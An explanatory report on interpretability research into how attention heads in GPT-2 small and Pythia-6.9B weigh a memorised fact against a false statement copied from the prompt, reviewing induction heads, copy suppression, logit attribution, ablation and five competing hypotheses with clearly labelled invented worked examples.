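# What Attention Heads Do with Counterfactual and Repeated Tokens

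## Attention heads, copying and the conflict prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. After the words "iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI published in 2019, gives its highest score to "Apple", an association it learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, put a false statement before the same words: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". "Google" now competes with "Apple" as the next word. The model can copy "Google" from the earlier sentence, but "Apple" appears nowhere in the prompt and can come only from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

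GPT-2 small scores the false answer above the true one in about 96% of 10,000 prompts of this kind, and Pythia-6.9B, a model about sixty times larger, does so in about 70%. In the remaining cases the model answers "Apple" despite the prompt. Much of the research into how the network produces that answer points to attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers agree that some heads favour the fact, as Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, but they disagree about how those heads do it.

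A *conflict prompt* states a falsehood and then has the model complete the same sentence. The answer from training (Apple) is the *factual token*, and the false answer in the prompt (Google) is the *counterfactual token*. These labels refer only to where an answer comes from. A model that gives the counterfactual token hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since "Google" is arguably the better reply after the word "Redefine".

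### From tokens to scores

Models work on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. At every position in a text the model outputs one number for each vocabulary entry, that entry's *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Here zₜ is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "Apple" by that of "Google" cancels the sum and leaves the exponential of the "Apple" logit minus the "Google" logit. Increasing this difference by one multiplies the odds of "Apple" against "Google" by about 2.7, whether the "Apple" logit rises or the "Google" logit falls. Much of the dispute over the heads is about which of these changes occurred.

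Between input and output runs the *residual stream*. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix; in GPT-2 small this vector is 768 numbers long. Each layer then adds two things to it. One is the output of an attention block, which consists of several heads. The other is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that handles each position on its own. For layer l:

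xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Each layer adds its output to the vector in the residual stream. As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains, the stream at any point is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by writing its negative. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, U, to get the logits.

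Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the logits can also be written as a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give this sum one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. Each head's term shows how much that head contributed to the final logits for "Google" and "Apple".

Models rescale the stream just before the unembedding, so the split holds only if one treats the scale as fixed. The split also counts only what a head adds directly. If a head in layer 5 writes something that a head in layer 9 uses, the resulting points are counted under layer 9.

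### What an attention head computes

MLPs work on one position at a time, so only attention heads carry information between positions. If "Google" is to influence what follows the last "by", some head has to bring it there. At position i a head outputs

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · xⱼVO

where the sum runs over position i and every position before it. The vector xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, V and O are matrices of learned weights, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, which sets how much of position j goes into the mix. The attention weights come from two further matrices, Q and K:

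Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √d )

The head makes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each candidate. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector. Softmax then turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one.

Elhage and colleagues call the first pair of matrices the OV circuit, which determines what a head writes once it attends to a token, and the second pair the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still explains attention in terms of these two circuits. Suppose the last "by" attends to "Google" with a weight of 0.6. Given that weight, what the head writes depends on the vector at "Google" and the OV circuit, not on how the QK circuit produced the weight. Two heads can therefore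 attend to "Google" equally strongly while one raises the logit for "Google" and the other lowers it.

Researchers can also look for copying in a head's weights. Multiplying the embedding matrix, V, O and the unembedding matrix together gives a table with a row for every token the head might attend to and a column for every token the model might predict. The online explainer *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* says that large positive numbers on the diagonal mean that attending to a token promotes that same token, which is copying, and negative numbers mean suppression. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it. Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues, and by that measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer toy model without MLPs were copying heads. They took the measure as strong evidence, not proof, because a head whose matrix has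 only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it attends to.

### Induction heads

The best-understood kind of copying continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. In the sequence A B x y A, an *induction head* raises the score of B after the second A because B followed the first A. This takes two heads in different layers.

In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from every position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B is now tagged as "preceded by A". In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the second A and compares it with these tags. The best match is at B, so the head attends there and its OV circuit raises B's logit.

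The shift by one place is essential because, as *Induction Heads*, a companion page to the same explainer, points out, a head attending to the matching A itself would only predict another A. The earlier head is also essential because, without its tags, a key contains no information about a token's neighbours. This is why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

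The last token of the iPhone prompt is "by", and "Google" follows the earlier "by". The tag at "Google" matches the query, so an induction head at the end of the prompt copies "Google" into the prediction. It would also copy "Apple" or a nonsense word in that position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads in a way that doesn't depend on which token is copied. It tests models on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where neither grammar nor knowledge can help, and counts a head as an induction head if it raises the score of the correct continuation. Lowering the score of the token that would continue the repetition is called *anti-induction*.

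Models learn to copy because training adjusts their weights to reduce the loss, and copying reduces the loss on repeated text. The loss for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Text often repeats names, technical terms, quotations and lines of code. Suppose an unusual surname has appeared once and is about to appear again. The loss on that token is 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 1%, but drops to 0.7 if copying raises the probability to 50%.

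Olsson and colleagues tracked this advantage during training by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th, which measures how much a model gains from having more context. The gain appeared abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that the bump came at a different time, the formation of the heads and the gain shifted with it. They judged the evidence that induction heads drive most of this gain to be strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but mostly correlational for large models.

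Copying lowers a model's loss on average because, in most writing, a word that followed a phrase once is likely to follow it again. Copying doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so it also repeats falsehoods.

### How the conflict prompts were made

Ortu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test whether one can edit a single fact inside a model. It has 21,919 records, each with a subject, a relation, a true answer and a false one. One row in *counterfact tracing*, a tabular version of the dataset, pairs "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with French (true) and English (false). Meng and colleagues wanted hard edits, so they picked false answers that started out with low scores compared with the true ones. This also suits the later use, because when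 a model outputs the counterfactual token, the likely source is the prompt and not a prior leaning towards that answer.

Ortu and colleagues turned each record into a prompt with the same pattern. It begins with the word "Redefine" and a colon, gives the subject, the relation and the false answer, and then repeats the subject and relation without the answer. Campregher and colleagues quote another example, which states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then repeats the sentence up to "is".

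Each record had to meet two conditions. Each answer had to be a single token, so that one logit could represent it. The model also had to complete the sentence correctly without the "Redefine" part, because otherwise the falsehood would not conflict with anything it had memorized. Ortu and colleagues drew 10,000 prompts at random for each of their two main models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) later found, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, that many of these prompts fail the second condition.

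The second sentence repeats the first verbatim up to the answer, which is the kind of repetition induction heads act on. The prompt therefore pits memory against copying when copying is strongest. Two positions in the prompt matter for nearly every experiment: the *attribute position*, where the counterfactual token appears, and the *last position*, where the model makes its prediction.

GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, arranged in 12 layers of 12. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, in 32 layers of 32, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, and the last layer of GPT-2 small is layer 11. Both models are old and far smaller than the commercial systems of 2026. Ortu and colleagues chose GPT-2 small because many earlier interpretability studies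 had used it, which makes results easy to compare. They added Pythia-6.9B to test whether their findings held in a different architecture and at a larger scale.

### Reading heads and intervening on them

The least invasive method, the *logit lens*, changes nothing in the model. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist multiplied residual vectors from the middle layers of GPT-2 by the unembedding matrix, as though the network ended there. Early layers gave guesses that were usually wrong but often of the right kind, and the guesses converged on the final prediction well before the last layer. One test text involved copying, since the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. At the second occurrence, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the words leading up to it were an exact repeat.

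In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They proposed a tuned version that learns a correction before applying the unembedding. Researchers still use both; *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the original as simple but powerful and the tuned version as better calibrated in the middle layers. Ortu and colleagues used the original but warned that it can mislead in early layers.

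The same multiplication works on the output of a single head, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls direct logit attribution. For conflict prompts, it gives the *logit margin*, Δcofa, which is the amount a head adds to the counterfactual token's logit minus the amount it adds to the factual token's. A positive margin favours "Google" and a negative one favours "Apple". The margin doesn't show how much each logit changed. A head that adds 2 points to "Apple" and 0.5 to "Google" has a margin of −1.5, as does a head that subtracts 1.5 points from "Google" and leaves "Apple" unchanged.

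Reading a head also does not establish that the model's answer depends on it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe 2019 experiments that drastically altered attention patterns without changing the predictions, and argue that only intervention can settle what a head does. The usual intervention is *ablation*, which means removing the head's contribution and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of texts.

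The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter because a head's output can be split into a constant part and a part that varies with the text. Zero ablation removes both, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) sets out, while mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that if a head adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input, setting it to zero may wreck the model's performance even though the head carries no information about the text.

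In newer models, replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages often have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.988 or more between the effects of the two methods in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often lie well away from zero. That experiment removed individual units rather than whole heads, but its result is still a reason to be careful with GPT-2, the model used in most work on conflict prompts.

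A head may have contributed to the output even if ablating it has only a small effect. Later components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Kadem and Zheng note that when two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little while removing both changes a great deal.

One can also turn a head up. Ortu and colleagues take a single attention weight, the one from the last position to the attribute position, and multiply it by a *scaling factor*:

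Aᵢⱼ ← α · Aᵢⱼ

At α = 0 the head gets nothing from that position, at α = 1 nothing changes, and above 1 that position contributes more. The multiplication comes after the softmax, so the head's other attention weights stay the same and the total no longer equals one. Before the softmax, extra weight on "Google" would have meant less weight on everything else. By the formula for hᵢ, the head's output changes by (α − 1) · Aᵢⱼ · xⱼVO, so an α above 1 adds more of what the head already wrote when attending to "Google". If the original weight was 0.6, then α = 5 makes it 3. A softmax cannot produce a weight above 1, so strong scaling can give the head a weight that never occurred in training.

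Scaling every weight in the row, instead of one, multiplies the head's whole output by α, so setting α = 0 is zero ablation. Campregher and colleagues suspect that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick scaled the whole row in their 2023 study of capital cities, but that paper does not specify which weights were scaled. If they did, the same α describes different interventions in the two studies. Dotsinski and colleagues also call multiplication by five an "ablation", a word that means removal elsewhere and in the rest of this report.

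## Five hypotheses and what each predicts

All five hypotheses start from heads that favour "Apple" over "Google" on the iPhone prompt. They also all predict that strengthening such a head should produce more factual answers and weakening it should produce fewer, which Campregher and colleagues stated as a separate hypothesis. They differ on which logit the head changes and on whether the head's effect depends on the statement in the prompt being false.

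### Raising the remembered answer

*Recall promotion* is the hypothesis that the head raises the logit of the answer the model learned in training. It goes back to *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), which used prompts about capital cities. One prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital of Poland is. Using 200 such prompts, the researchers measured how much each head in Pythia-1.4B contributed to the logits of the memorized answer ("Warsaw") and the prompt's answer ("London"), and looked for heads that consistently favoured one. They named the heads that favoured the memorized answer "memory heads", which "promote the prediction towards the memorized answer", and the heads that favoured the prompt's answer "in-context heads". They predicted that turning up a memory head would yield more memorized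 answers and that turning it down would yield more answers from the prompt.

A recall head would most naturally work by attending to the subject, here "Poland", and carrying "Warsaw" to the last position. Earlier work, which Yu and colleagues cite, had found that attention heads can extract a fact from the subject's position.

Recall promotion, taken literally, goes beyond what Yu and colleagues measured. They measured the difference between two logits, so a head that only lowered the logit for "London" would also have qualified as a memory head. They add in a footnote that this role may not be the head's only function and that other heads may share it. They also examined the weights of their chosen memory head, L15H7, and found that it promotes geography-related words. They took this as a sign that the head handles one kind of information and does not write a general "truthfulness" signal.

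### Lowering the copied answer

A head can favour "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google", without raising the score of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small favours factual information "by penalizing the counterfactual attribute rather than promoting the factual one". Campregher and colleagues drew a more specific hypothesis from this, that the heads work "by suppressing tokens that the model considers non-factual answers". Under this hypothesis, *selective counterfactual suppression*, the head lowers the score of "Google" because "Google" conflicts with facts stored in the model, and it would not lower the score of a true answer.

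Ortu and colleagues did not go that far. All their prompts state a falsehood, so "penalizing the counterfactual attribute" describes which token was penalized, not why. They also say their result is consistent with earlier work on the suppression of copying in general. Some of the confusion may come from the name "factual recall heads", which Campregher and colleagues report that the 2024 paper uses for these heads. That name fits recall promotion better than the paper's own finding.

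A selective head would need information about the conflict. After "iPhone was developed by Google", an earlier layer could in principle compare "Google" with the remembered answer and write a signal at the attribute position that they disagree. The head's QK circuit could then attend to that position only when that signal is present. Ortu and colleagues don't describe such a circuit, and their results can be explained without one.

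*General copy suppression* requires no information about truth. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, define it in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. A later head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier occurrence of the token.
3. The head writes to the residual stream in a direction that lowers the token's logit.

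For example, given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its score, so "war" becomes the top prediction. The phrase contains no false statement, and "love" is just the wrong next word.

The same steps would produce anti-induction. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post about the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing give the example of a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again. Induction heads predict "Obama" as the next token. In response, a copy-suppressing head attends to the earlier "Obama" and lowers the score of "Obama" as the next token, even though it may well be the right continuation.

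The hypothesis also leaves out the limits of this claim. McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression as the main role of L10H7, not its only role, and they do not explain exactly when it switches on or how strongly. In the blog post, they say the project's main limitation is their poor understanding of the head's query input. So the truth of a statement could still affect how strongly the head suppresses it.

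Campregher and colleagues' version, their hypothesis 2.2.2, is narrower because the heads suppress only induction. McDougall and colleagues' algorithm covers any token that is both predicted and present in the context, including "love" in their example, which doesn't continue a repeated sequence. The difference hardly matters on conflict prompts, since the second sentence repeats the first. Both versions imply that the head should also work against copying a true statement.

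*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found suppression in a task that doesn't involve factual truth. Models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters had to choose between a correct name and a repeated one in each sentence. In each model, the researchers picked the head that did most to keep the model from choosing the repeated name. All three heads attended strongly to the second occurrence of that name and lowered its logit, and this suppression developed later in training than copying did. This makes it more plausible that models commonly learn general copy suppression, but it doesn't establish that the same heads determine the answers to conflict prompts.

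### Heads whose effect changes with the prompt

Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) proposed *copy regulation* in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, which repeated the GPT-2 experiments of Ortu and colleagues. They describe the heads as "copy regulators" that suppress copying from a false statement in the prompt and promote copying from a true one. This hypothesis makes the same prediction as selective counterfactual suppression when the statement is false, but when it is true, copy regulation predicts that the heads raise the copied token, while selective suppression predicts that they do nothing.

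It is hard for one head to both reward and penalise the same token. Attention weights are never negative, so a head can't turn a penalty into a reward by attending more or less to a position. If the head lowers "Apple" after a false statement about Apple and raises it after a true one, either the vector at the attribute position differs between the two cases in a way that the OV circuit converts into opposite signs, or the reward comes from another position. Selective suppression is easier, since the head's attention could drop towards zero when the statement is true.

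The *mixed roles* hypothesis is that one head serves both memory and context. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue against the assumption that each head serves only one. They write that influential heads "simultaneously contribute to both memory and context", which they call superposition. The balance between the two depends on what the head receives from earlier layers.

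Li and colleagues compared two kinds of conflict between memory and context. One swaps a false answer into a single sentence, much like the iPhone prompt. The other adds a coherent paragraph of evidence supporting the false answer. Some of the heads that most favoured memory with the single sentence favoured context with the paragraph. The context was false both times, so its truth can't explain the reversal, and copy regulation alone would not predict it.

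Their evidence comes from scaling or removing components and measuring how the probability of each answer changes. Those changes include the effects of how later layers respond, so a head could have a mixed role in this sense without itself writing both answers to the output. The hypothesis also allows almost any result on a single type of prompt, so testing it requires comparing results between prompts.

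All of these hypotheses except mixed roles came from work on GPT-2 and Pythia. Dotsinski and colleagues found much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, so a hypothesis could be right about L10H7 and still describe newer models badly.

### A worked example with invented scores

Suppose that after the iPhone conflict prompt everything in the model except one head gives "Apple" a logit of 10, "Google" 16 and the filler word "the" 9. The numbers are invented, as are the head's contributions at normal strength:

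- A recall-promoting head adds 2 to "Apple".
- A selective suppressor, a general suppressor and a copy regulator each take 2 from "Google".
- A mixed head adds 3 to "Apple" from memory and 1 to "Google" from context.

Each of these heads has a logit margin of −2. If α multiplies the head's whole output and no later component reacts to the change, the three logits are as follows.

| Kind of head | Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
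|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall promotion | Apple | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| | Google | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| | the | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Selective suppression, general suppression or copy regulation | Apple | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Google | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| | the | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mixed roles | Apple | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| | Google | 16 | 17 | 21 |
| | the | 9 | 9 | 9 |

For every kind of head, "Apple" trails "Google" by 6 points when the head is removed, trails by 4 at normal strength, and leads by 4 at α = 5. The difference between the two answers therefore can't, on its own, distinguish the five kinds of head.

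The filler word's probability distinguishes promotion from suppression. If these three tokens were the whole vocabulary, the recall-promoting head at α = 5 would give "Apple" a probability of about 98% and "the" almost none. A suppressing head at the same α would give "Apple" about 72% and "the" about 27%, because it lowers the score of "Google" without raising that of "Apple", which leaves "the" only one point behind "Apple".

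Now suppose the prompt contains the true statement instead: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Memory and copying both support "Apple", so suppose the rest of the model gives it a logit of 17. The logit of "The" stays at 9, and the logit of "Google", which no longer appears in the prompt, drops to 4. Only the logit of "Apple" depends on the head.

| Kind of head | "Apple" at α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
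|---|---|---|---|
| Recall promotion | 17 | 19 | 27 |
| Selective suppression | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| General copy suppression | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| Copy regulation | 17 | 19 | 27 |
| Mixed roles | 17 | 21 | 37 |

The selective suppressor does nothing because there is no falsehood to suppress. The general suppressor subtracts 2 points from "Apple" at normal strength and 10 at α = 5, which puts "Apple" below "the". At that strength, the model would fail to repeat a fact that is in both its memory and its context. For the mixed head, memory and context both contribute to "Apple", for a total of 4.

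### Predictions for five tests

The example leads to the predictions below. The columns for true statements and for subjects without a clue give predictions for a strengthened head, and the column for random tokens gives predictions for the head at normal strength.

| Hypothesis | Falsehood, head removed | Falsehood, head strengthened | True statement | Repeated random tokens | Falsehood, no clue in the subject |
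|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall promotion | Fewer true answers | More true answers | True answer's score rises | No effect | More true answers |
| Selective counterfactual suppression | Fewer true answers | More true answers | No change | No effect | Fewer false answers, often replaced by fillers |
| General copy suppression | Fewer true answers | More true answers | Fewer true answers | Head lowers the correct continuation | Fewer false answers, often replaced by fillers |
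| Copy regulation | Fewer true answers | More true answers | True answer's score rises | No clear prediction | Fewer false answers, often replaced by fillers |
| Mixed roles | Fewer, if memory outweighs context | More, on the same condition | True answer's score probably rises | Depends on the contribution from context | More true answers, if memory outweighs context |

Researchers have run all of these tests in some form.

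Removing or strengthening a head on conflict prompts does little to distinguish the two suppression hypotheses, because "Google" is both the false token and the copied token. A head that lowers falsehoods and a head that lowers copies will both lower "Google" by the same amount, whatever the value of α. Running 10,000 such prompts instead of 100 makes the measurement more precise but doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, since every prompt has the same structure.

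Another weakness of removal is that GPT-2 small already gives the false answer on nearly all conflict prompts, so removing a head can turn few true answers false. In the invented example, "Google" is the top answer with or without the head, so a count of top answers would show no change even though removal widens the gap from 4 points to 6.

How one strengthens the head also matters. Ortu and colleagues scale only the head's attention to the attribute position. This would hardly affect a recall head that reads "Apple" off the subject, because its attention to the subject stays the same. Yu and colleagues instead multiply the head's value vectors (the xV in the formula for a head's output), which would also scale a recall head's contribution. If true answers increase when only attention to the attribute position is scaled, that is some evidence against a head that works only by reading the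 subject.

When the statement is true, the copied token, "Apple", is copied but not false, so a general suppressor should suppress it and a selective one should not. Campregher and colleagues, who proposed this test, predicted that strengthening the heads would not significantly change performance under the selective hypothesis and would reduce it under the general one.

A model that has just been given the right answer will repeat it nearly every time, which leaves accuracy little room to rise. The test therefore has to measure logits or probabilities to distinguish a copy regulator from a selective suppressor. A very large α can also damage a model's output whatever the head normally does, so the test needs a comparison with other heads scaled by the same amount.

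Selectivity might also come in degrees. For example, a head might subtract 2 points per unit of α from a false copy and 0.4 from a true one. In the true prompt, it would subtract 2 points from "Apple" at α = 5, leaving it at 15 and still well ahead. At α = 25 it would subtract 10, putting "Apple" below "the". A drop in accuracy at high α would therefore rule out a head that never lowers true answers, but not this one. Comparing how many points the copied token loses per unit of α in the two prompts would be more informative. That comparison is still imperfect, because copy suppression should respond more strongly to a more confident prediction, and memory and copying both support "Apple" in the true prompt.

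A repeated string of random tokens is neither true nor false, so a strictly selective head should leave the continuation alone, and a recall head would have nothing to recall. If the head suppresses the correct continuation anyway, it must be doing something more general than suppressing falsehoods. It could still be a head that penalises copying by default and stops only when the copied token matches what the model has memorised. The true-statement test is needed to rule that out.

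The last test is to check what replaces the false answer. Yu and colleagues tested one prompt that states "Apple A5 is developed by Google", where the subject contains the true answer. Another head could copy "Apple" from the subject, so a correct reply needn't come from memory. In the invented example, "iPhone" doesn't contain the word "Apple", and the logit of 10 for "Apple" came from memory alone.

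In an example where the subject has no clue and the memory is weaker, the true answer starts at 8. A recall-promoting head at α = 5 raises it to 18, above the false answer at 16. A suppressing head at α = 5 lowers the false answer to 6, but "the", at 9, is still above the true answer. If a clue in the subject raised the true answer from 8 to 10, the same suppression would produce a correct reply. Suppression therefore predicts a large gap between prompts with and without a clue, and recall promotion predicts a smaller one.

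*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) reports a related result for a different intervention, adding a steering vector at chosen layers. At some token positions, this reduced copying considerably but did not restore recall of the fact.

General copy suppression applies to "Apple" as well as "Google" when the subject contains the clue "Apple" and the model also predicts it. Strengthening the whole head could then lower both answers. Strengthening only its attention to the attribute position would lower "Google" alone and make the head look more selective than it is.

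## Measuring what each head adds to the two answers

Before changing any heads, Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to measure what each layer, block and head of GPT-2 small adds to the two answers. They published the results in 2024, and two groups repeated the measurements in 2025. The model favours the counterfactual token in 96% of the 10,000 conflict prompts, so in those prompts its components' contributions must add up in favour of that token.

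Many of the prompts behind that figure are flawed. When Dotsinski and colleagues removed the false statement from the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer was the top prediction in only 5,179 of the 10,000, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. In the other GPT-2 prompts, the false statement had at best a weakly stored fact to override. Dotsinski and colleagues built a cleaner set of 6,098 prompts, and GPT-2 small still gave the false answer in 95% of them. Their measurements of blocks and heads also closely matched the originals, so the flaw doesn't explain the results.

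### Layers and blocks

At the last position, the logits for both answers are below 1 in the early layers and rise to about 15 by the end. The logit for "Google" becomes clearly higher than the other after the fifth layer, and the gap keeps growing.

To find out what creates this lead, Ortu and colleagues calculated the logit margin, Δcofa, for every attention block and MLP. In layers 0 to 4 the margins are close to zero. In later layers the attention blocks almost always have larger margins than the MLPs, which makes sense because only attention heads can bring the false answer to the last position. Dotsinski and colleagues measured peaks of about 1.3 for attention blocks, in layers 7 and 9, and about 0.7 for MLPs. The attention block in the final layer reduces the lead, with a margin of about −0.8.

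Ortu and colleagues also applied the lens at other positions. In early layers, the false answer shows up most strongly at the attribute position, as expected, because it is the token there. The true answer shows up most strongly at the subject. At the subject in the second sentence, the first MLP raises the true answer's average logit from 0.9 to 1.93.

Some of that is probably the lens picking up a word already in the prompt rather than the model recalling a fact about the subject. Many subjects in the GPT-2 prompts contain the answer, as "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Honda Aviator" do. Dotsinski and colleagues found that neither answer was strong at the subject in prompts about arts and entertainment, which tend not to reveal the answer.

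### Heads on each side

An attention block's margin is the sum of its heads' margins, and a few heads account for most of it. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favour "Google". L9H6 and L9H9 together make up 65% of the margin in layer 9, and L7H2 and L7H10 make up 75% of the positive margin in layer 7.

Among the heads that favour "Apple", L10H7 supplies 33% of the network's total negative margin and L11H10 supplies 37%. These are shares of the negative contributions only, so they don't mean that the two heads cancel 70% of the push towards "Google".

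L10H7 and L11H10 favour "Apple" but attend mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do. Ortu and colleagues called this surprising, since a head that favours "Apple" might be expected to attend to "iPhone", the subject of the fact. Unlike the copying heads, these two lower the logit of the false answer. L10H7 contributes −1.13 to it and L11H10 contributes −1.05, the two lowest values of any head in the network. Neither head gives the true answer an unusual boost, since its logit in both is below the average for the two layers. From this, Ortu and colleagues concluded that the heads work by suppression. Dotsinski and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

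Taken at face value, a contribution of −1.13 multiplies the odds of "Google" by e^−1.13, or about 0.32, relative to a token that the head doesn't affect. The two heads together multiply them by about 0.11. On most prompts, the rest of the network outweighs this large effect.

Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering the false answer may be easier to learn than raising the true one. The structure of a head makes this plausible. To lower "Google", the OV circuit only has to write the negative of the token it reads. To raise "Apple" from the same position, it would need information about which answer "Google" had replaced, since in a prompt about a games console that answer might be "Nintendo". An earlier head would first have to move information about the subject to the attribute position.

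The order of the layers also fits copy suppression, which needs an earlier component to predict the token. The copying heads in layers 7 and 9 run before L10H7 and could supply that prediction. L10H7 can't respond to L10H0 and L10H10, which run in parallel with it, but L11H10 can. The order only shows that such a response is possible.

### What the margin leaves out

Ortu and colleagues could describe this effect as suppression only because they looked at the two logits separately. A margin of −1.13 could come from any of these three invented heads.

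| Invented head | Added to "Apple" | Added to "Google" | Added to every other token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |
| B | +1.13 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |
| C | +1.13 | 0 | +1.13 | −1.13 |

Head A suppresses "Google" and head B promotes "Apple". Head C seems to promote "Apple" too, but it has the same effect on the probabilities as head A, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. To tell whether a head promotes one answer or suppresses the other, one therefore needs to know how it changes the logits of other tokens as well as those of the two answers.

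The published figures for the two real heads also show that the margin can mislead about which head lowers the false answer more. L11H10 has the larger share of the negative margin, 37% against 33%, but it lowers "Google" by less. If the shares and the logits are averages over the same prompts, the two heads must differ in their effect on the true answer, "Apple". If L10H7 doesn't change the logit of "Apple", its margin is −1.13. L11H10's margin is then 37/33 times as large, about −1.27, so it must add about 0.22 to "Apple". If instead L11H10 doesn't change "Apple", L10H7 must lower it by about 0.19. In both cases, each head still changes "Google" more than "Apple".

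*Copying Before Suppression* uses a stricter measure for its task of choosing between two names. It subtracts the repeated name's logit or an unrelated name's logit, whichever is larger, from the correct name's logit. Lowering the repeated name's logit therefore stops improving the score once it falls below the unrelated name's. In four models at an early stage of training, the researchers replaced the outputs of heads that favoured the repeated name with average outputs. The ordinary logit difference between the two names clearly improved in all four models. The stricter score also rose in all four, but its confidence interval excluded zero in only two.

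A logit can also fall because a head adds less to it than before. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". In Gemma 3 12B, some heads that normally raise the logit for "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" in the negated question and so add less to "Madrid". Some MLP neurons also promote an alternative such as "Paris". The logit falls by 1.5 whether a head's contribution drops from 2 to 0.5 or from 0 to −1.5, but only in the second case does the head push the logit down. L10H7 and L11H10 look more like the second case, because their contributions to "Google" are the two most negative of any head.

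### Splitting the prompts by category

An average over 10,000 prompts can also hide heads that do different things on different topics. Campregher and colleagues looked for such heads in 2025. They used GPT-4o to assign a category, such as location, language or organization, to the subject and the answer of each sentence pattern, and checked the results by hand. Then they measured the heads' margins in each category.

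To separate the influence of the subject from that of the answer, they compared groups of 124 prompts that differed in either subject category or answer category, but not both. In GPT-2 small, changing the answer category altered the heads' contributions far more than changing the subject category did. The six main heads varied in strength across categories, but each always contributed more to the same one of the two answers.

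Heads in Pythia-6.9B varied much more with the type of answer. L20H18, the head that most favours the true answer, has little effect when the answer is an organization. L21H7, a weaker head that also favours the true answer, matters mainly for organizations. L18H10 and L24H5 favour the true answer for some types and the false answer for others. L24H5, for example, favours the false answer when the answers are locations and the true one when they are languages.

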